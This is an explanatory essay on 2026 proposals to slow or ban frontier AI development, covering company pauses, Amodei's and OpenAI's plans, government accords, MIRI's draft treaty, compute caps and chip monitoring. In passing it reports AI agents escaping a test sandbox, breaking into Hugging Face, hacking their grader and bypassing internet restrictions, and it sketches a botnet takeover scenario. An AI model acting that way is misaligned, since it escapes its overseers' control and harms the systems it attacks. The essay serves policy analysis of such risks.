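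A company that seriously fears losing control of AI might not want to win such a race. Suppose that continuing while the other slows down is worth only 2. Each company would then slow down if it were sure the other would, but would continue if it were sure the other would continue. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B slows down. Slowing down is worth 3*p* to A on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow down only if *p* is above one half. Coordination is harder with more rivals. If A benefits from slowing down only when every rival does too, and A thinks each of three rivals has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all three will is 51%. With five rivals it is 33%.

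Frightened companies may therefore need only reliable evidence that their rivals have slowed down. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would not slow down even with that evidence, so they also need a penalty. With the scores in the table, any expected penalty above 1 makes slowing down the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 2.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June it had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches'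 *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, says the company will never have to keep that pledge because one of the rivals is bound to refuse. A conditional promise can still help if the rivals are frightened too and can check that everyone has slowed down, because it gives each of them more reason to expect the others to do so.

### The July incident and the employees' statement

The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from an isolated test environment. The agents worked together, attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Better isolation might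 have prevented these incidents, so they don't by themselves show that development is too fast. But people worried about losing control of AI could now point to real cases at two leading companies.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, also appeared in July. Its 1,386 signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that AI research may soon be automated, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone.

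The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights the doubts and differing views that some of them added in comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. Sutskever thinks pacing can work only internationally.

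The statement attracted so many signatories because it asks for an option to slow down, which even people who hope never to use it can support. It is good evidence that many senior researchers think a slowdown may be necessary, but weak evidence for any particular way of bringing one about.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) set out a more definite plan on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress will still seem fast. He gives two reasons for having changed his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds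 of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this forecast, but the July swarm had already shown the kind of misbehaviour he has in mind.

Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. He still thinks it made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could make good use of "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Bostrom's advice to take most of the delay once advanced systems exist rests on a similar idea.

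The first of Amodei's three steps is to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trained it or what its staff do with it before release. Embedded evaluators would watch the training process, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

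Access of this kind has already produced information that outsiders could not have obtained. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But evaluators who are there by invitation cannot order a company to stop. They can provide the evidence that frightened companies need, but they cannot impose the penalties that would restrain the others.

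In the next step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some useful coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to release better products more slowly look much like a cartel. Critics immediately used the word "cartel", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. A government could grant a safety exemption, but it would then have to make sure companies did not also use their meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

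The last step is an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, mainly China. Amodei recognises that compliance would be hard to verify, and he wants to keep the American export controls on advanced chips. These controls may lengthen the American lead and so make it easier for American companies to slow down. They also give China reason to suspect that pacing is a way to preserve that lead, especially as Amodei presents keeping it as an advantage of the plan.

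Gaining the year or two he hopes for nevertheless requires global cooperation. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so they could lose their whole lead if they alone slowed down for a year or two.

The leading powers will not slow down much without verification, but verification takes time to build, and the slowdown is partly meant to provide that time. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, proposes slowing down first and using the time to build checks against covert development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities and a shared system for monitoring incidents. Amodei starts with verification, although he does not insist on a strict order. Starting with verification seems easier, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind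 its rivals. Simple checks could then support a short slowdown, and better checks could support a longer one.

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. Demis Hassabis said its direction was correct but the details needed work, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic also suspended some of their own work in 2026.

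| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August, by OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
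| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Indian Express still described OpenAI's largest run as on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI says the run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began its September pause after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

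OpenAI later said that this pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). The company had presumably lifted much of the pause by late November, when Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* noted the release of new versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models.

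On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

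The newsletter Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic's schedule changed in some way, but objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay because they never saw the original date and won't see the new one. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, among the investor risks in the prospectus for its stock market listing. This suggests the announcement was not entirely new, but it also makes the delay more credible, since a company can face legal action for misleading investors in a prospectus. Evaluators embedded in the company could confirm the dates.

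Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet a company that progresses at twice last year's rate could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay stops much less than all of Anthropic's work. Its value for safety depends on how productive the extra work is. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, six weeks removes about 1% of it. At the 70% a year that Bostrom imagines for the first months after AGI, six weeks would remove about 13%.

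The supply of new products hardly changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two smaller models within the next few weeks. It released new versions of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Google released Gemini Neon that month. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after the calls to slow down. These models mostly came from training that had begun earlier, so a delay to pretraining in November could affect only later releases. The August and September pauses were also too short to change release dates much.

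Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly did not see it as a serious loss.

### Limits on self-improvement

Amodei wants to replace voluntary delays with law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block the release of dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also restrict the use of new models to build their successors, and would slow frontier development as a whole.

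Legislators could pace the frontier as a whole by capping the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Alternatively, they could forbid companies to train or deploy a model above a certain capability level until its safeguards had improved to match. Amodei prefers the second approach and would let a regulator set the levels. A cap on computing power is easier to check, but it would apply equally to careful and careless companies. Capability thresholds reward companies for solving safety problems, as long as the regulator can tell whether they have solved them.

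The restriction on self-improvement would require a company that trains a significantly more powerful model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait has the most effect when research is fastest. If each new model takes four months to help produce the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to six or seven months, slowing it by a third or a little more. If automation cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to three or four months, slowing it by two-thirds or more. However fast research became, a 60-to-90-day wait would allow at most four to six generations a year. Anthropic's present 14-day rule would allow up to 26, so it is useful as a trial but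 would do little to restrain an intelligence explosion.

The rule has gaps even at 90 days. During the wait, a company can still do research with its previous model, and it might divide one large improvement into several small ones to stay below the threshold. Safety work is exempt, and under Anthropic's voluntary rule the company decides what counts. That matters because better methods for controlling a model often make it more useful too. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check the borderline cases, so the rule depends on the embedded evaluators.

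OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman want a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Brockman points out that monitoring is getting harder because advanced models do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning.

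OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower scores are better. A score of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure takes little compute and is hard to saturate, but Pachocki concedes that companies calculate it differently, so their scores are hard to compare. A model can also gain dangerous skills through reinforcement learning after pretraining has fixed its basic ability to predict text. Perplexity might therefore show that a company has crossed a threshold, but a good regulator would not rely on it to rule that out.

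OpenAI argues that companies need shared standards so that the more cautious ones are not at a competitive disadvantage (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Its proposal does not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan does provide for penalties, through a regulator that can block a release, but it could take effect too late. If Congress took as long as New York did with its RAISE Act, a federal law proposed in December 2026 would take effect in October 2028, well after many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research.

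### What governments did

The US government had already delayed some models before any of these proposals. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #167* that the government blocked Anthropic from giving more customers access to Mythos in May, though he doubts that it had the legal power to do so. In June it told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 and approved customers one by one, because of fears about cyberattacks. Altman expected the general release a couple of weeks later. Hashim concludes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the United States had in effect begun to license frontier models without a defined standard for what makes one safe.

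These orders show that a government can delay a release within days. They probably reduced the danger from outside attackers, but they did not slow training. A company that cannot sell a model can still use it for research, so an intelligence explosion could continue inside the company while the government holds back its products.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI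 CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not set up a common auditor or specify how to test a model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms in part as "police yourselves". Outside audits could still discover problems, and the signatories accept that their promises might one day become law. But the accord does not limit the pace of AI development and has not slowed it so far.

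The agreements between the United States and China are similar in this respect. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that neither government had explained what it would have to report. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods would help with verification, since inspectors from the two countries need to agree on what a test result means.

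Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen agreement covers a much wider range of decisions. An unwritten rule is hard to apply to them. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is taking part in the decision, but may have no chance to question it. The agreement might lower the risk of an accidental war, but it does not affect how fast companies develop AI.

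The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet once more in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle what counts as a serious incident.

### The case against slowing down

Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Around the time of his September meeting with Xi, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the first transformative AI could belong to an authoritarian state, a danger Amodei also takes seriously.

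This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by one country, but a weak argument against a short one. Miailhe puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, so a delay of a few months would be unlikely to put China ahead. A lead also does not help a country whose companies lose control of what they build. The administration held back two American models because of what hackers might do with them, which suggests that it accepts some delay.

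Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that the industry does not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). He welcomed the White House accord, under which each company is responsible for its own technology, as "a significant positive step" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Meta's delay shows that competition leaves room for some caution. But a company has much stronger commercial reasons to hold back a model that might embarrass it or harm its customers than one that is safe to sell but speeds up research everywhere. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is less relaxed than Zuckerberg. He wrote in November that researchers would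 have to depart from the "default path" if people are to remain in control.

China's position is harder to establish, because most of what is known about the talks comes from American officials. The two governments use different names for their dialogue. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). China has accepted talks, a channel for incidents and a principle about military decisions, none of which commits it to slow down. Its government may see little reason to do so while it is behind and American export controls are meant to keep it there. But a country that expects to lose a race has something to gain from an agreement to slow it, provided the agreement does not keep that country behind. An offer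 to relax some controls in return for inspections would test which consideration matters more to Beijing.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

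### Who should set the pace

Nearly all the detailed plans for pacing come from the companies the plans would restrain. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture by frightening the public into accepting rules that would protect it from competitors. The charge gained force in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws.

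The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public and most people distrust the industry. The leak weakens his reply, since it revealed lobbying that had been private. However, Amodei's published principles do not look much like an attempt at capture, because he would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones and companies that complied would still be liable for the damage they caused. A slowdown could still benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead, and evaluators and licences would take up a larger share of small developers' income. Legislators could reduce both problems by applying the rules only to the most capable models and paying the evaluators with public money.

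Miailhe reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution. Each company chose its own thresholds, and companies have moved them as competition intensified. These changes are a better reason to distrust self-regulation than any theory about Anthropic's motives, because they would happen even if everyone involved were sincere.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued in the magazine Noema that a citizens' assembly should set the pace of frontier development. In such an assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Its members would not be running for office or hold shares in an AI company. An assembly also suits this question because the right speed depends on how much risk people will accept in return for earlier cures and greater wealth, and engineers have no special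 authority on that. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

An assembly on AI could decide what level of risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence of safety must be. It would be less suited to setting technical thresholds, which may need revising every few months, and could leave those and the measurements to a regulator. It would also take time. France's 150-member citizens' convention on the climate met from October 2019 to June 2020, and the government adopted only part of what it recommended. An assembly on AI that began early in 2027 might report by the end of the year. Its members would speak for only one country, though, so other governments would still have to be persuaded to accept the same pace.

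## Banning superintelligence until it is safe: the treaty proposals

Supporters of a prohibition want governments to halt development short of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they have good evidence that going further is safe. Pacing, by contrast, would let companies keep building stronger models, only more slowly. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the general case for a prohibition. The most detailed legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article.

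ControlAI, a British campaign group, concentrates on persuading legislators. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, proposed a worldwide limit on computation in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). In the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he called for the United States to ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries. The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, would put all frontier development under one international body. Aguirre would support that too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own proposal.

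### Why stop instead of slowing down

Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. He imagines a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than she does. They would do nearly five months of work in one of her working days, and she could not follow their decisions or correct them in time. A superintelligence would also be far harder to understand than any staff, so he compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern could never tell whether it did.

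The comparison is convincing about supervision, since people could hardly check a superintelligence's decisions one by one. But people would design the AI, unlike the ferns, which had no part in designing General Motors, and they might not need to check every decision if they could give it reliable goals beforehand. Scher and colleagues think developers can't yet do this. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, nobody can write a goal into them directly, and models still cheat and lie despite their developers' efforts. Aguirre allows that a system built by quite different methods might one day have safety properties that mathematicians could prove.

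Bostrom would pause only once AGI exists, but Scher and colleagues want to stop before any AI can automate AI research. Once an AI can do that, a ban on large training runs would not be enough, because anyone who had the model could use it to look for ways to build a better one with less computing power. Governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

The drawback of stopping early is that safety researchers have only older models to study. If their work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, a 30-year halt removes 96% of the original risk. At 2% a year, the same halt removes only 45%. The case for a long ban therefore depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

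### What the ban covers

The MIRI draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can't wait to find out whether a system meets this definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build one. Some drug laws similarly presume that anyone carrying a large enough quantity intends to sell it.

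Aguirre's target is broader. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would prohibit systems that have all three at the level of the best humans. He would encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of them, such as a self-driving car that is autonomous but narrow, or a highly intelligent system that only answers questions and so has little autonomy. He admits that improving a system in one respect tends to improve it in the others, so Tool AI and AGI may be hard to keep separate.

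American legislators have also had difficulty defining superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It covers AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A summary of the bill in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) also includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), but a court might read the definition as covering it. A numerical limit on training avoids this problem, because a company can calculate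 in advance whether a run is legal.

### The compute limits

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Aguirre and the MIRI team propose very different limits in FLOP.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report training above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, and inspectors must approve it |
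| Governments prohibit training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Counts towards the total | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |
| Speed at which a system may run | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed limit |

The H100, a common AI chip made by NVIDIA, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses as its standard. In practice, a training run might achieve half of that. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so 16 of these chips would perform

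16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP.

That is twice the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval, but about 2% of the level it would prohibit. The same 16 chips would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years if they used less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast. About 780 chips could do it in a month. A data centre with 100,000 chips could do it in less than six hours, so monthly inspections would be of little use. The same data centre would take nearly eight months to reach Aguirre's limit.

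Aguirre set his cap above the size of any training run up to March 2025. He says such a cap might prevent a runaway to superintelligence but probably not AGI, for which he relies mainly on liability. Companies that built highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without proof of negligence, and their executives could be personally liable. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute used to train strong open models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but would need a special exemption to train another as large.

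### Finding and watching the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Each country would have to give a new technical body a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

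Large sites are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. The MIRI team thinks intelligence services could probably locate a cluster of 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects difficulty below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass the treaty's limit in 23 days but would need 64 years to reach Aguirre's higher limit. The treaty's low limit is therefore hard to enforce completely, but it leaves a wide margin of safety if someone breaks it.

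New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML supplies. Two or three companies dominate the production of specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, and Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty led by Beijing. Taiwan might accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

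Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables would let a data centre serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, install cameras and rerun samples of the work the operator had declared. If none of this convinced the inspectors, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

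Security features inside the chips could eventually replace some inspectors. Aguirre suggests locating a chip by timing its reply to a signed message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Scher and colleagues expect features that can withstand a hostile government to take two to five years to develop.

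The draft's procedure for inspecting suspected secret sites has a weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their own intelligence services. Even so, negotiators could easily adopt the convention's rule.

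### Penalties and the end of the ban

Each country would set its own criminal penalties. Under the American bill, individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and surrender their technology for destruction. The Executive Council could order more monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop when the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

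These powers would also apply to countries that never joined or had left. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. No earlier arms treaty seems to require so much of a country that withdraws, as the MIRI team acknowledges.

The conditions for lifting the ban are much vaguer. A public statement from October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, set "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support as conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. But the articles of the treaty contain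 none of these conditions. The treaty has no end date, and the United States and China could each block any lasting change to its limits.

This makes Bostrom's worry about permanent bans realistic. A halt of about 40 years is close to what his formula gives in the example that counts future generations, and about four times what it gives when only living people count. A permanent halt would be wrong on both views. Negotiators could reduce the risk of a permanent ban by writing the conditions for lifting it into the treaty and having an independent scientific panel report regularly on whether developers had met them.

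### Sabotage without a treaty

States might also restrain one another without signing anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would not try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing threats that states can already make, not calling for attacks.

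Deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust each other or agree on a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers it promising because it would slow both sides down, but doubts that it could stop AI progress permanently. It also warns that threats could escalate into war. If companies learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

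That warning has become more urgent since Anthropic tightened its security in 2026, because measures that keep out thieves tend to keep out saboteurs too. A government that expected its rival's defences to improve would have a reason to attack early. It would also have to guess how close the rival was to success. Nuclear deterrence involves less guesswork, because it threatens to punish an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before a secret project is finished.

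MIRI's treaty ultimately relies on threats similar to MAIM's, but its inspections and numerical limits would give governments much better evidence before they acted. It would also let states prove they were complying, which a state under suspicion in a MAIM standoff has no agreed way to do.

### Better algorithms

Compute limits become weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ models after a little over four years. Developers would then need no permission to obtain abilities that the treaty had originally prohibited. After a little over six years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁷ today.

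The limit on unregistered chips would have to shrink as well. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after about four years the limit would be roughly one home computer. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved nearly two years' worth of computation.

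The MIRI team concludes that a treaty has to restrict research too. The treaty would ban work on substantially better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor in this way.

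American law has restricted technical information before, with mixed results. Since 1946 it has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and no court has finally decided whether that is constitutional. The government also controlled encryption as a munition until 1996, but by then the methods had spread around the world. AI research resembles encryption more than bomb-making, because a good idea fits in a short paper and anyone with a computer can try it.

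The draft assumes that existing models can do little to advance AI research. That was reasonable in August 2025, but a year later Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code. A treaty that left such models in unrestricted use would leave its members with automated researchers that nobody could interview. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that delay would make monitoring more expensive or even impossible. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore probably have to regulate the use of the strongest models, making it considerably more intrusive than their draft.

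### Cheating and the arms-control record

Rivals have accepted very intrusive inspections under past arms-control treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left. The START I treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 cameras. States have also accepted limits that required them to give up weapons they already had, as in 1922, when the naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of their largest warships.

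Other agreements are less encouraging. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Large data centres resemble missile factories, but research on algorithms is more like biology, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building.

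Successful cheating would also matter more. A state that hid a few missiles from START inspectors would have gained little, but a state that secretly built superintelligence might dominate all others or destroy everyone. To have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, a ban could have no more than about a 0.35% chance of failing each year, or about 2.1% if it only had to last five years. A ban that collapsed after ten years would still have helped by allowing ten years of safety research, unless the collapse set off a more reckless race.

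Ord argued in 2026 that a treaty between the United States and China is possible. Aguirre suggests both might want one because, if humanity lost control of AI, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of their countries too. A government that believed this would mainly need assurance that its rival had also stopped. But one that expected to control its own superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat, and verification can't change that expectation.

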